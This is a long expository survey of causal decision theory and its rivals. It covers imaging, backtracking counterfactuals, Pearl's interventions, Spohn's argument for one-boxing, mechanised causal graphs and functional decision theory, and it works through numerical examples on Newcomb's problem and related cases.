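U(A) = Σ Crᴬ(w) × V(w)

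Philosophers call the procedure imaging. Collins (1996) explains it in *Supposition and Choice* with an analogy to mud spread over a table. Each point on the table is a world, and the depth of mud at a point is your credence in it. To conditionalize on an act, as EDT requires, you wipe off all the mud outside the region where you do the act. To image on the act, you instead slide each bit of that mud to the nearest point inside the region.

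Suppose you are evenly undecided in Newcomb's problem and the predictor is 99% accurate. Supposing that you one-box changes your credences as follows.

| World | Before | Conditionalizing | Imaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full, you one-box | 0.495 | 0.99 | 0.50 |
| Empty, you one-box | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.50 |
| Full, you two-box | 0.005 | 0 | 0 |
| Empty, you two-box | 0.495 | 0 | 0 |

Conditionalizing on one-boxing discards the large credence in "empty, you two-box" and scales up the rest. Imaging on one-boxing instead moves that credence to "empty, you one-box", because the nearest one-boxing world has the same box contents. Under imaging, one-boxing is therefore worth 500,000 and two-boxing 501,000, which are the causal totals for x = 0.50.

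Joyce deliberately left the definition of Crᴬ open. You can define it using counterfactuals, a partition like Lewis's, or conditional chances, depending on your view of causation. Joyce preferred counterfactuals because he thought evaluating an act means asking what would happen if someone did it.

### One theory or several?

In a *Preface to this edition* (2016), Skyrms recalled of the versions of CDT that "with some auxiliary assumptions these were all the same theory". Armendt, who worked on the foundations of CDT, judged the versions very similar in spirit but thought their differences philosophically significant. How much these assessments conflict depends on how innocuous the auxiliary assumptions are.

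Lewis's formula reduces to Gibbard and Harper's under two innocent-looking assumptions, that there is always a fact about what each act would lead to and that each outcome settles everything you care about. Getting from Sobel's formula to Lewis's requires more. Rabinowicz (2009), in *Letters from Long Ago*, traces the gap to the assumption that your credence in each result, given your act and how things depend on it, must equal that result's chance.

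Someone with a premonition violates this. Suppose a ticket costs 60 and pays 100 if a fair coin lands heads. You are certain that the chance of heads is one half, but you have a hunch that the coin will land heads if you buy the ticket, and your credence in heads conditional on buying is 0.7. Lewis's formula gives the ticket a value of 0.7 × 100 − 60 = 10, so you should buy it. Sobel's formula uses the chance instead and gives 0.5 × 100 − 60 = −10. Lewis knew about such cases and set them aside as "much more problematic for decision theory than the Newcomb problems".

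The Faulty Signal case is harder to dismiss because it involves neither chance nor a hunch. In *The Faulty Signal Problem*, Listwa (2018) imagines that Bill has a remote control that has two buttons, A and B, and sends a signal back in time. Three worlds are relevant to the case.

| World | Bill presses | Signal sent | Remote |
|---|---|---|---|
| u | A | A | Working |
| w | B | B | Short-circuited |
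| x | A | B | Short-circuited |

If u is actual, the nearest world in which Bill presses B is w. If w is actual, the nearest world in which he presses A is x, not u, because a short-circuited remote sends the B-signal whichever button he presses.

Because of this asymmetry, Lewis's formula gives no value for pressing B. In u, dependency hypothesis K₁ is true: pressing A would send the A-signal and pressing B would send the B-signal. In w and x, K₂ is true, and either button would send the B-signal. To value pressing B, Lewis needs V(B & K₁), the value of pressing B while K₁ is true. But if Bill pressed B, K₂ would be true instead. No possible world combines B with K₁, so V(B & K₁) is undefined, and so is the sum. Raising Bill's credence in neglected possibilities won't help, because B & K₁ is not a possibility.

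Sobel's formula does not have this gap. To value pressing B, Bill moves his credence in u to w and his credence in x to the B-world nearest x, and leaves his credence in w where it is. Listwa concludes that a genuinely causal theory must use imaging, and that Lewis, by using conditional credences inside each K, keeps part of EDT's view of the agent as a producer of evidence.

Skyrms's remark is still correct as he worded it. Lewis's formula assumes that every act is compatible with every dependency hypothesis, as he acknowledged in a postscript to his article. The Faulty Signal case violates that assumption. But Lewis held that backward causation is possible, so he could not dismiss the case as incoherent, and he gave no advice for it. The ordinary Newcomb problem involves no backward causation or premonitions, and all the versions recommend two-boxing there for the same reason.

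### Why the past stays fixed

That reason is an assumption about which counterfactuals are true. Suppose the predictor is perfect and you have just two-boxed and left with $1,000. Gallow notes that people can hear both of these sentences as true:

- If you had one-boxed, the being would have predicted it, so you would have got $1,000,000.
- If you had one-boxed, the being would still have predicted two-boxing, so you would have got nothing.

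The first sentence is a backtracking counterfactual, which says how the past would have been different if a later event had been different. Ordinary speakers use such counterfactuals freely. *Two-boxing is irrational* gives the example of a man obsessive about getting eight hours' sleep. He got up at 8am, and it seems true that if he had got up at 6am, he would have gone to bed at 10pm rather than midnight.

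Causal theorists need the second sentence, and they usually take their grounds for it from Lewis (1979), in *Counterfactual Dependence and Time's Arrow*. On Lewis's account, A □→ O is true if O holds in the A-worlds most similar to the actual world. He ranked similarity by four standards, in descending order of importance:

1. Avoid large, widespread violations of the actual laws of nature.
2. Maximize the region of space and time in which particular facts match exactly.
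3. Avoid even small, local violations of the laws.
4. Approximate similarity in particular facts counts for little or nothing.

Suppose the world is deterministic, you in fact two-boxed, and the opaque box was empty. There are three candidates for the nearest world in which you one-box. In the first, the past is the same as the actual past until just before your choice. Then a tiny violation of the laws, which Lewis called a miracle, leads you to take one box. Perhaps a few extra neurons fire. The actual laws hold from then on, and you find the box empty. In the second, a similar miracle happens two days earlier and turns you into a one-boxer. The being foresees this and fills the box, so you get the million. In the third, there is no miracle, and the past differs in some way as far back as it goes.

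The world with the late miracle is the closest to the actual world. Its miracle is as small as the one in the early-miracle world, and it matches the actual world exactly for two more days. It also ranks above the lawful world, which has no miracle, because Lewis gives exact match more weight than avoiding small miracles. So the box would still have been empty. As Kment explains, the rule allows exceptions for backward causation, and it lets the past differ slightly just before the act so that the change can be smooth. Elga raises an objection that depends on physics, arguing in *Statistical Mechanics and the Asymmetry of Counterfactual Dependence* that in many ordinary cases the ranking fails to keep the past fixed at all.

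Now run Gibbard and Harper's formula again with backtracking allowed. Instead of the contents of the box, you hold fixed whether the being has read you correctly, and your credence that it has is 0.99. The states are then the correct and incorrect predictions, so:

- One-boxing: 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 0 = 990,000
- Two-boxing: 0.99 × 1,000 + 0.01 × 1,001,000 = 11,000

These figures exactly match EDT's, even though every weight is a credence in a counterfactual. Lewis's formula gives the same totals if you build the dependency hypotheses from backtracking counterfactuals. Neither formula recommends two-boxing unless it excludes backtracking counterfactuals. Dorst uses similar considerations in *Counterfactuals and Causal Decision Theory* to argue that theorists who follow Gibbard and Harper must either accept a theory much closer to EDT than it first appears or stop explaining CDT in terms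 of counterfactuals.

### Is the ban circular?

Terry Horgan, a philosopher who defended one-boxing in 1981, charged that two-boxers argue in a circle when they defend using non-backtracking counterfactuals to guide your choice. A two-boxer will probably say that, whatever is in the opaque box, you would be $1,000 poorer if you left the other box behind. But that "would" is already non-backtracking. On the backtracking reading, you would be $999,000 richer. Her defence therefore relies on a premise that someone who doubts the ban on backtracking doesn't have to accept.

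Causal theorists can reply that they may choose their own terms. *Two-boxing is irrational* attacks two-boxing, but it grants that Gibbard and Harper may stipulate the kind of conditional they mean, whatever English speakers say about sleepers. This protects their definition, but Horgan can grant it too, since a stipulation about a word gives you no reason to give up a million dollars.

A better reply appeals to causal influence. Gallow explains that causal counterfactuals, by definition, hold fixed everything except your choice and what it causally influences. On this account, the two-boxer rules out backtracking because she thinks you have no influence over yesterday's prediction. This is an ordinary belief about causes rather than one drawn from a theory of conditionals, and most one-boxers share it. But counterfactuals can then no longer explain what causal influence is, because you need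 to know what you influence before you can tell which counterfactuals are true. Skyrms openly accepted this consequence. Lewis hoped to avoid it by ranking worlds using only laws and matching facts.

The two-boxer still has to show that influence is what matters to choice, and her best evidence comes from cases other than Newcomb's problem. If the man whose father was either S or T relied on backtracking counterfactuals, he would reason that if he chose baseball, his father would have been T, and he would give up graduate school for that reason. Nearly everybody finds this absurd, including many one-boxers. This gives her a reason to prefer the non-backtracking reading without assuming the answer to Newcomb's problem, though a one-boxer can still look for a relevant difference between the cases.

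A one-boxer who defends backtracking has a similar problem. He might say you should focus on the worlds in which the prediction matches your act, because you are almost certain that the actual world will be one of them. He would then be choosing worlds by how probable they are given the act, which is EDT's standard. Horgan's charge is therefore weaker than it seems, since backtracking counterfactuals are no easier to justify from neutral premises.

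### Whether "causal" is a misnomer

If these formulas use counterfactuals, the name "causal decision theory" may be a mistake. People often attribute this complaint to Collins, whose subtitle calls the name a misnomer, but he has a more unusual reason. He thinks CDT differs from EDT in how you revise your beliefs when you consider an act. EDT uses conditionalizing, which is for updating when you actually learn something, while CDT uses imaging, which is for supposing something to see what would be the case. Collins grants that philosophers use counterfactuals to analyse causation and that this explains the name, but he thinks it is the wrong way to look at the theory.

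Collins supports this with a puzzle about desire. Followers of Hume hold that desires are distinct from beliefs. Their opponents think that wanting something might just be believing that it would be good, so that your degree of desire for A equals your credence in a proposition A°, "A is good":

V(A) = Cr(A°)

Lewis had shown that this equation can't hold in general if V is news value. In Collins's short version of the proof, the equation has to hold whatever you learn, including A itself, and this requires Cr(A°) to equal Cr(A° | A). Suppose you learn only that A or A° is true. That raises Cr(A°) and leaves Cr(A° | A) unchanged, so the equality fails unless you were already certain about the matter or indifferent to it.

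The proof relies on conditionalizing. With imaging, each world's credence moves independently of the credence in every other world, and Collins shows that the equation can then hold. He concludes that Lewis, a committed Humean, had helped found a theory that deserves the name "anti-Humean" at least as much as "causal".

Collins is right that the formula for imaging doesn't include causation, but it also doesn't determine which world is nearest. If the nearest one-boxing world to "empty, you two-box" were "full, you one-box", imaging would favour one-boxing. So supposing an act, rather than updating on it, isn't enough to produce standard CDT's advice. Anyone using imaging must also decide what to hold fixed, and causal theorists do so by asking what your act can influence.

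A simpler reason not to equate causation with counterfactual dependence is that causation normally runs one way, while counterfactuals can run both ways. If the sleeper's bedtime caused him to wake at 8am, his waking didn't cause his bedtime. But it can be true both that he would have woken earlier if he had gone to bed earlier and that he would have gone to bed earlier if he had woken earlier. Likewise, if either you or an exact copy of you had stayed silent, the other would have too, though neither of you affects the other. Only the ban on backtracking makes counterfactual dependence one-way, and it removes the dependence between the copies altogether.

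### Hedden's counterfactual decision theory

The philosopher Brian Hedden argued in 2023 that the counterfactual theory is not a form of CDT and is better than CDT. His own theory is Gibbard and Harper's formula with the standard, non-backtracking counterfactuals, so it also recommends two-boxing. He argues against the idea that you should judge an act by how likely it is to cause good results. Kment finds this idea in most statements of CDT and calls it Optimal Effect.

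In one of Hedden's cases, as Gallow reports it, you want a window broken and don't care how. Someone else has just thrown a rock that will break it. If you throw yours, which takes some effort, it will knock the other rock aside and break the window itself. Suppose the broken window has a value of 10 and the effort a value of −1. If you count only what each act causes, throwing is worth 10 − 1 = 9 and doing nothing is worth 0, so you should throw. That is plainly wrong, because the window will break anyway. If you instead use counterfactuals and count what would happen if you did each act, doing nothing is worth 10 and throwing is worth 9.

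Gallow replies that every published version of CDT gives this second answer. He distinguishes two causal relations. Token causation holds between particular events, such as your throw and the window's breaking, and it matters for blame. If you throw, you owe someone the price of a window. Causal influence holds when one thing makes a difference to another, and it matters for control. Whether you throw has no influence on whether the window breaks. In his reading, the "causal" in CDT has always referred to influence, although Lewis and Skyrms sometimes wrote loosely of an act's consequences. *Sobel's strictly causal decision theory* identifies a possible exception, a definition of Sobel's that seems to count only an act's causal consequences.

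Another of Hedden's cases concerns acts that you value for themselves. Before dinner you can go for a walk or sit at home. You like walking, and you would like cake for dessert, but the cook has already made either cake or jello. Going for a walk doesn't cause itself, so Hedden suggests that a properly causal theory would ignore the pleasure of the walk. Gallow answers with Lewis's formula. Let walking and cake together be worth 4, either one alone 2 and neither 0, and let cake and jello be equally likely. Then walking is worth ½ × 4 + ½ × 2 = 3 and sitting at home is worth ½ × 2 + ½ × 0 = 1. The formula includes the pleasure of the walk because it uses the value of each combination of act and circumstances, not just the value of the act's effects.

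Hedden's remaining objection concerns acts that the past and the laws of nature determine, where Lewis's small miracles themselves become a problem. In the window and walk examples, he and Gallow agree about what you should do and about the calculation that shows it. They disagree about whether influence, defined by what would have been different, is causal enough for a theory based on it to be called causal. Lewis wanted to leave room for such disagreements, so he stated his main formula in terms of causal dependence and kept his analysis of that dependence as a separate thesis. Someone could reject his counterfactuals, substitute another account of influence and still be a causal decision theorist.

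## Interventions on a causal graph

Lewis's formula allows other accounts of causal influence, and causal graphs provide one that doesn't rank possible worlds. Statisticians and computer scientists use these graphs to predict what would happen if someone changed one part of a system. The computer scientist Judea Pearl gave an exact rule for such changes. In Newcomb's problem, his rule holds the past fixed by deleting the arrows that lead into your act.

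### Observing an act and setting it

No chain of arrows in a causal graph leads back to where it started, and the variables with arrows into X are X's parents. As Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2018), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, define it, the graph also includes a probability for each value of each variable given its parents. You multiply these to get the probability of a complete course of events:

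P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁ | parents of x₁) × … × P(xₙ | parents of xₙ)

This product builds in the causal Markov condition: once you know a variable's parents, you learn nothing more about it from any other variable it doesn't affect.

Newcomb's problem has two chains of arrows, which start from your disposition to take one box or two:

- disposition → prediction → contents of the opaque box → payoff
- disposition → act → payoff

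Suppose you think you are equally likely to have either disposition. You always act on the one you have, and the predictor reads it correctly 99% of the time. If you learn that you one-box, you can infer that you have the one-boxing disposition, so

P(full | one-box) = 1 × 0.99 + 0 × 0.01 = 0.99

Pearl writes do(one-box) for an intervention that sets the act to one-boxing. To work out its effects, you delete the factor for the act from the product and put in one-boxing wherever the act appears as a parent. The act then carries no information about your disposition, so both dispositions keep their probability of 0.5:

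P(full | do(one-box)) = 0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.5

The result for do(two-box) is also 0.5. One-boxing is therefore worth 500,000 and two-boxing 501,000. As in Lewis's formula, the weights are the same for both acts.

The do-operator also works for someone who is certain that she will two-box. Her credence in a full box given one-boxing is undefined, because calculating it would mean dividing by her credence in one-boxing, which is zero. Calculating P(full | do(one-box)) doesn't involve that division, and the result is 0.01.

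With even credences, the do-operator gives the same figures as imaging. This follows from a theorem in Huber's *Intervening is Imaging is Conditioning*, which shows that in graphs without loops, the probabilities after an intervention are always imaging probabilities. Huber also proves that these imaging probabilities are conditional probabilities. If supposing an act can be a form of conditioning, CDT and EDT might share a single rule.

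### Is a choice an intervention?

Glymour and Meek, in *Conditioning and Intervening* (1994), had already argued for such a rule. On their view, everyone can use Jeffrey's formula, but an evidential theorist conditions on the act, while a causal theorist conditions on an intervention that brings it about. Stern's *Decision and Intervention* quotes their diagnosis that the difference "does not turn on any difference in normative principles" but on whether an intervention occurs when someone decides.

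We can represent an intervention on your act by adding a variable to the graph, with an arrow into the act and no arrows into the variable itself. When the variable is active, it fixes your act regardless of your disposition. Neither the intervention variable nor the prediction affects the other, and they have no common cause. By the Markov condition, they are independent, so conditioning on an intervention to one-box leaves your credence that the box is full at 0.5.

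You have good reason to doubt that you are intervening, however. Stern points out in *The Chances of Choices* that if you were intervening, the predictor couldn't predict your choice. But you know that she reliably predicts the choices of people in your position, and you have no reason to think you are an exception.

Let r be your credence that your choice is an intervention, and suppose r is the same whichever act you choose. Your credence in a full box is then 0.5r + 0.99(1 − r) given one-boxing and 0.5r + 0.01(1 − r) given two-boxing. The difference is 0.98(1 − r). Jeffrey's formula favours one-boxing whenever this difference exceeds 0.001, which means whenever you are less than about 99.9% sure that you are intervening.

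A two-boxer can reply, as Stern explains, that a choice is genuine only if it is causally independent of the other factors in the graph, and that standards of rational choice apply only to genuine choices. On this view, you should ignore the possibility that you aren't intervening, however likely it is. This preserves the case for two-boxing, but the advice is for a situation you are almost certain you're not in.

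Wolfgang Schwarz, in *Interventionist decision theory without interventions* (2017), thinks this requires too much of a choice. In the graph above, your disposition fully determines your act, and the predictor makes mistakes only because she reads your disposition imperfectly. Nothing else can change your act, so no possible event in the graph is an intervention on it. You can still calculate with the do-operator, since deleting a factor is just arithmetic, but Glymour and Meek's rule requires an event to condition on. A robot whose disposition fully determined its acts would still have decisions to make, and a theory of rational choice ought to apply to it.

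Schwarz adds that interventions can be available and still be the wrong thing to consider. Suppose random electromagnetic fluctuations in your muscles sometimes make you take one box, whatever your disposition. They count as interventions in the technical sense because they break the link between your disposition and your act. But you can't control them, and your beliefs and desires don't affect them. By conditioning on one, you learn what to expect if your arm twitches, but that doesn't help you decide what to do.

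### Uncertainty about the chances

Glymour and Meek's rule also has a problem when you are unsure of the chances. Stern illustrates this with two meteorologists, a pessimist and an optimist. The pessimist gives a 0.8 chance of rain in New Orleans and a 0.8 chance of bad air in Shanghai, while the optimist gives 0.4 for each. Both treat the two events as independent. You know that one of them is right and think each is equally likely to be, so your credence in bad air is 0.6. Then you see rain in New Orleans. Your credence that the pessimist is right rises to two thirds, and your credence in bad air rises to about 0.67, although you are still certain that the two events have no causal connection. So even if the Markov condition holds for chances, it doesn't hold for the credences of someone who is uncertain about those chances.

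The same thing can happen with interventions. Schwarz's numbers fit the smoking gene case, where smoking is harmless. Suppose you have equal credence in two hypotheses:

- **H₁**: there is a 0.9 chance that you will intervene to abstain and a 0.9 chance that you will stay healthy.
- **H₂**: both chances are 0.1.

The intervention and your health are independent under each hypothesis. But if you intervene to abstain, your credence in H₁ rises to 0.9, and your credence that you will stay healthy becomes 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. If you intervene to smoke, your credence that you will stay healthy is 0.18. Jeffrey's formula can therefore favour giving up a harmless pleasure because doing so would be good news, even when you condition on interventions.

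Stern's solution in 2017 was to evaluate each act separately under each hypothesis. His interventionist decision theory uses the formula

U(A) = Σ Cr(K) × [Σ Cr(O | do(A) & K) × V(O)]

where each K is a causal graph with its chances filled in. The inner sum runs over outcomes. Because the weight is Cr(K) for every act, abstaining can't raise the weight of H₁. The probability of staying healthy is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5 for both acts, so you should smoke.

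Schwarz replies that this formula makes interventions redundant. By the time you choose, the opaque box is already full or empty, so you can represent Newcomb's problem with two causal models, one in which the chance of a full box is 1 and one in which it is 0. Within each model, the probability of a full box is the same whether you condition on the act or on an intervention, and two-boxing is better by 1,000. This is essentially the theory of Lewis and Skyrms, with causal models as the dependency hypotheses. It avoids the question of whether you are intervening, but you have to choose to build the contents of the box into the models. If you use a single model in which the contents are still uncertain, conditioning on the act makes one-boxing better again.

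In *The Chances of Choices*, Stern looks for a way to keep Jeffrey's formula. He considers the view that a choice is genuine only if, just before you make it, you have the same chance of choosing each option. Your chance of abstaining would then have to be the same under H₁ and H₂, so abstaining would be no evidence about which is true. Your credence in staying healthy would remain 0.5. Stern describes this view as commonsensical if naive and doesn't claim to have shown that it is true. It also implies that people with a strong disposition either way don't make a genuine choice, though their choices are the easiest to predict.

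Hitchcock's *Conditioning, intervening, and decision* (2016) extends Glymour and Meek's proposal to cases with crystal balls and time travellers. He assumes the agent is certain of a single causal model, so the problem about uncertain chances doesn't arise. Stern's *An Interventionist's Guide to Exotic Choice* introduces a new way of updating on the evidence in crystal-ball and time-travel cases. According to *Decision and foreknowledge*, the theories Hitchcock and Stern propose for these cases differ from orthodox CDT only when you have foreknowledge of the results of your choice.

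### Where to cut the graph

Under the do-operator's definition, you could use the same graph and numbers but set the disposition instead of the act.

| Operation | P(full), one-boxing | P(full), two-boxing | Value of one-boxing | Value of two-boxing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observe the act | 0.99 | 0.01 | 990,000 | 11,000 |
| Set the act | 0.5 | 0.5 | 500,000 | 501,000 |
| Set the disposition | 0.99 | 0.01 | 990,000 | 11,000 |

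Setting the disposition changes the prediction through ordinary causes that run forward in time. A causal theorist can agree that a one-boxing disposition is worth having and still insist that you are now choosing an act rather than a disposition. *Decision theory*, an online discussion of how Pearl's method applies to artificial agents, explains that if an agent represents its choices by setting an action variable, its programmer has to give it a probability for the prediction that doesn't depend on the agent's actual choice.

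The result also depends on which variables the graph includes. If you leave out the disposition, you need an arrow between the prediction and the act to account for their correlation. Setting the act removes an arrow from prediction to act, so you should two-box, but it leaves an arrow from act to prediction in place, so you should one-box if the graph has that arrow instead. Both graphs fit the same probabilities. Since the prediction comes first, the arrow from act to prediction looks like backward causation, but one causal theorist has defended it without believing in backward causation.

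### Spohn's causal argument for one-boxing

The philosopher Wolfgang Spohn had defended two-boxing since 1976, but he came to defend one-boxing without giving up CDT. In *Reversing 30 years of discussion*, Spohn (2012) adds the agent's decision situation to the graph. This situation includes the beliefs and desires that she bases her decision on and the intention she forms. His argument has four steps.

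1. The act and the prediction correlate, but neither causes the other, so they must have a common cause.
2. The act's only direct cause is the agent's decision situation.
3. The decision situation could itself be the common cause. The predictor may pick up on your commitment to one-boxing, which later leads you to take one box.
4. If so, deciding to one-box helps to bring about the prediction that fills the box, and a causal theorist should decide to one-box.

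Spohn took from Eells the idea of including the decision situation in the graph. In Eells's graph, an earlier common cause affects the decision situation and the prediction by separate routes, which fits his metatickle argument for two-boxing. Spohn's graph supports one-boxing because an arrow runs from the decision situation to the prediction.

Spohn finds the argument even more convincing for the toxin puzzle, which the philosopher Gregory Kavka published in 1983. A scientist offers you $10,000 if, by midnight, you intend to drink a toxin at noon tomorrow that would make you ill for a few hours. A brain scanner checks your intention, and you get the money whether or not you drink. At noon you will have no reason to drink, which seems to make it impossible to form the intention tonight. Spohn's answer is to make a real decision to drink before midnight. That decision causes both the scanner's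 reading and your drinking, and the money is worth much more to you than avoiding the illness.

Spohn still has to connect his graph with the usual decision graph, which leaves out the decision situation. When he deletes a common cause from a causal graph, he normally draws an arrow from its earlier effect to its later one. Here the arrow would run from the prediction to the act, and cutting the arrows into the act would remove it and restore two-boxing. He therefore makes an exception and draws the arrow from the act to the prediction. He calls it a "shadow arrow" because it stands for the missing common cause and doesn't mean that the act affects the past. He argues that the time order shouldn't matter, since if the decision had another effect after the act, an arrow from the act to that effect would survive the cut. But a causal theorist can reply that neither arrow should survive, because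 the act affects neither the prediction nor the later event.

The argument also requires you to have decided before the prediction, but you might not hear about the boxes until you are standing in front of them. Spohn admits that this may be the weak part of his account. He suggests that you could have been committed to one-boxing all along and discover this when you deliberate, just as you believed there were no polar bears in Africa before anyone asked.

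Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, objects that people can reconsider a view and come to a different conclusion. In his version of the problem, you enter a deliberation room after the boxes have been filled and have plenty of time to think, with pencil and paper if you want them. You are free to change your mind in the ordinary sense of "free", which doesn't require your choice to be undetermined. To represent this, the graph needs a later decision:

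- early commitment → prediction
- early commitment → later decision → act

If you set the later decision, the prediction stays as it was, so two-boxing is again better by 1,000.

Spohn excludes this graph by definition. For him, being decided includes refusing to reconsider, so if you expect to decide again, you haven't decided yet. This makes sense in the toxin puzzle, where the scientist asks you for an early decision. In Newcomb's problem nobody asks for one, and someone still weighing the arguments in front of the boxes has not decided by Spohn's standard. His argument gives a causal theorist a good reason to commit herself before the prediction, but not to one-box if she is still undecided afterwards. A reply to Spohn, *Unboxing the Concepts in Newcomb's Paradox*, reaches one-boxing differently, by adding non-causal knowledge to the causal graph.

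### One diagram for three theories

MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, give each ordinary variable a further parent, its mechanism, which fixes how the variable depends on its other parents. The mechanism of your act is your decision rule, which specifies what you would do after each possible observation. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor's mechanism depends on that rule:

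- decision rule → act → payoff
- decision rule → prediction mechanism → prediction → payoff

EDT, CDT and FDT then correspond to three expected utilities:

- **EDT**: E[U | act, observations]
- **CDT**: E[U | do(act), observations]
- **FDT**: E[U | do(decision rule)]

Conditioning on the act gives you information about your rule and, through it, about the prediction. Setting the act cuts the arrow from the rule to the act, so you learn nothing about the prediction. Setting the rule changes both the act and the prediction. One-boxing is therefore better under EDT and FDT, and two-boxing is better under CDT.

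FDT's formula also leaves out what you have observed, which matters if both boxes are transparent. In the 2023 version of that problem, the predictor fills the second box if and only if she predicts that you would one-box on seeing it full. Once you see the money, you should two-box under EDT as well as CDT. Under FDT, you compare rules as if you hadn't looked, and the rule of one-boxing when you see a full box does better. MacDermott and colleagues call this feature updatelessness. They have the prediction depend on your rule because someone who one-boxed only when the box was empty would make any simple prediction of their act wrong.

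You can combine updatelessness with an ordinary causal graph, and this gives a fourth theory, updateless CDT.

| Theory | Operation | Newcomb's problem | Transparent boxes | Prisoner's dilemma with a copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | Condition on the act | One-box | Two-box | Stay silent |
| CDT | Set the act | Two-box | Two-box | Confess |
| Updateless CDT | Set the rule in a physical graph | One-box | One-box | Confess |
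| FDT | Set the rule in a logical graph | One-box | One-box | Stay silent |

Updateless CDT and FDT use the same formula but give different advice in a prisoner's dilemma against a copy that has your source code. Updateless CDT uses a physical graph, where that code is a common cause of your rule and the copy's, so setting your rule doesn't change the copy's. FDT uses a logical graph, where an arrow runs from your rule to the copy's, because changing how the code works would change it for both prisoners.

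Experiments can supply some of the probabilities these theories need. For EDT, you can observe how similar agents fare after each choice. For CDT, you could assign acts to similar agents at random, provided the predictor can't foresee the assignments. In such a trial of Newcomb's problem, the opaque box would be full equally often in both groups. A one-boxer can accept that result and deny that it should guide someone whose choice the predictor did foresee. For FDT, MacDermott and colleagues concede that nobody can yet say how to find the probabilities, even in principle, without something like a formal theory of logical causation. The do-operator determines the rest of the calculation once you have a graph and have chosen which variable to set. But you need some other way to decide whether your choice sets an act, a disposition or a rule, and whether an arrow belongs between two copies of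 the same program.

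## Functional decision theory and dependence on a function's output

Functional decision theory links two copies of a program even when they are too far apart to affect each other. It adds a variable to the graph for the program's output, with arrows to both copies and to any accurate prediction of them. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, explain the idea with two calculators, one in Paris and one in Tokyo, that are both given 6288 + 1048. If you see 7336 on the Paris display, you can be almost certain that the Tokyo display also shows 7336. No signal has passed between them, but they agree because both compute the same function on the same input.

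Yudkowsky and Soares say that when two systems compute the same function, their behaviour "subjunctively depends" on it. Subjunctive dependence is another name for logical dependence, and it requires more than correlation. If the calculators in Paris and Tokyo both happen to be pink, buying a green one for Paris wouldn't have changed the colour of the one in Tokyo. Subjunctive dependence also covers ordinary causation, since a scribe who copies down the Paris display would have written a different number if the display had been different. Calculators built independently by humans and aliens on opposite sides of the universe would also agree, even though they lack the shared history that might explain why two calculators on Earth agree.

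*Cheating Death in Damascus* (Soares and Levinstein 2017; published in a journal as Levinstein and Soares 2020) states that different implementations of one function give identical results "for logical rather than causal reasons". Not everyone accepts that contrast between logical and causal, but functional decision theory's advice depends only on whether the link between those results belongs in the graph.

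### Timeless and updateless decision theory

Functional decision theory grew out of discussions on LessWrong, a website that Eliezer Yudkowsky started in February 2009. The *Timeline of decision theory* dates Wei Dai's post *Towards a New Decision Theory* to 13 August of that year. Six days later, Yudkowsky posted *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, a summary of the unpublished "timeless" decision theory he had been referring to. His one-sentence version begins "Choose as though controlling the logical output of the abstract computation you implement" and extends that control to every other instance or simulation of the computation.

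Like Christiano, Yudkowsky argues that a graph needs a variable for the unknown result of a calculation, even if you know the physical state of every machine doing it. He adds a case in which faulty transistors sometimes cause mistakes. Two calculators working out 123 × 456 show 56,088, and a third shows 56,086. You would treat the three displays as evidence about a single correct answer, as you would treat three symptoms as evidence about a single disease, so the unknown answer behaves like a common cause in your credences. Timeless decision theory treats your own decision as such an unknown answer and applies the do-operator to it. Yudkowsky (2010) claims in *Timeless Decision Theory* that this change is enough to recommend one-boxing and cooperation in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma.

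Dai models your decision-making as a program S, whose input X contains everything you remember and observe. If S returns Y on X, then every program that calls S with that input receives Y, and every program logically equivalent to S also returns Y. Dai treats the physical universe as a larger program that runs S inside it. On his account, you should choose the output that makes the larger program's whole run go best by your own standards.

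He applied this to counterfactual mugging, a problem that Vladimir Nesov had posted that March. You have $100, and a predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, she asks you for the $100. If it lands tails, she gives you $10,000, but only if she predicts that you would have paid after heads. The coin has landed heads. Dai still counts both ways it could have landed. With a perfect predictor, the values are:

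- Paying: 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 10,100 = 5,050
- Refusing: 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 100 = 100

So you should hand over $100 even though you get nothing back. The LessWrong article *Updateless Decision Theory* notes that you would refuse under CDT or EDT, although before the toss both theories would have favoured agreeing to pay. Dai's theory became known as "updateless" because you still take the tails outcome into account after seeing heads.

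### The formula

Soares and Levinstein describe FDT as a generalization of Dai's theory and a successor to Yudkowsky's. Yudkowsky and Soares write it as

FDT(P, G, x) = argmaxₐ E(V | do(FDT(P̲, G̲, x̲) = a))

The symbols mean the following:

- **x** is everything you have observed.
- **P** is your credences, including your credences about what various mathematical functions return.
- **G** is a graph of how each variable, physical or mathematical, depends on the others.
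- **a** is an available act, and **argmaxₐ** picks the act that makes the expression after it largest.
- **V** is the value of the outcome to you, and **E** is its expected value.
- **FDT(P̲, G̲, x̲)** is a variable in your model for what your decision function returns, given P, G and x.

Without the underlining, the formula would be circular, because you would need to know your decision before you could calculate it. The underlining means you only need a name for your decision, just as you can refer to "the answer to 123 × 456" before doing the multiplication. The formula takes the graph G as given. Yudkowsky and Soares say they don't know how to discover such a graph from observation and experiment, and they rank this as perhaps the largest open problem for the theory.

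They write CDT in the same notation:

CDT(P, G, x) = argmaxₐ E(V | do(ACT = a), OBS = x)

CDT and FDT set different variables, and they also use the observation x differently. CDT conditions on OBS = x, while FDT uses x only to identify which output to set. A theory could differ from CDT in either of these ways without differing in the other.

### Newcomb's problem and the smoking gene

In Newcomb's problem, the function's output has arrows to both your act and the prediction. Setting the output to one-boxing therefore gives a 0.99 chance that the box is full, and setting it to two-boxing gives a 0.01 chance. One-boxing is worth 990,000 and two-boxing 11,000, as under EDT. Under EDT, the 0.99 comes from inferring what kind of person you are from your act, whereas under FDT it measures how accurately the predictor has worked out the function you are computing. So FDT still values one-boxing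 at 990,000 if you are certain you will two-box, while EDT's value for one-boxing is then undefined.

Someone who follows FDT can predict that she will one-box, so she is 99% sure that the box is full. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that she still shouldn't take the extra $1,000, because to consider two-boxing she has to suppose that her decision function returns a different answer, and the prediction changes with it. She can suppose this without believing that anything travels back in time. She thinks it makes no more sense to vary her decision while holding an accurate prediction of it fixed than to vary one calculator's answer while holding the other's fixed.

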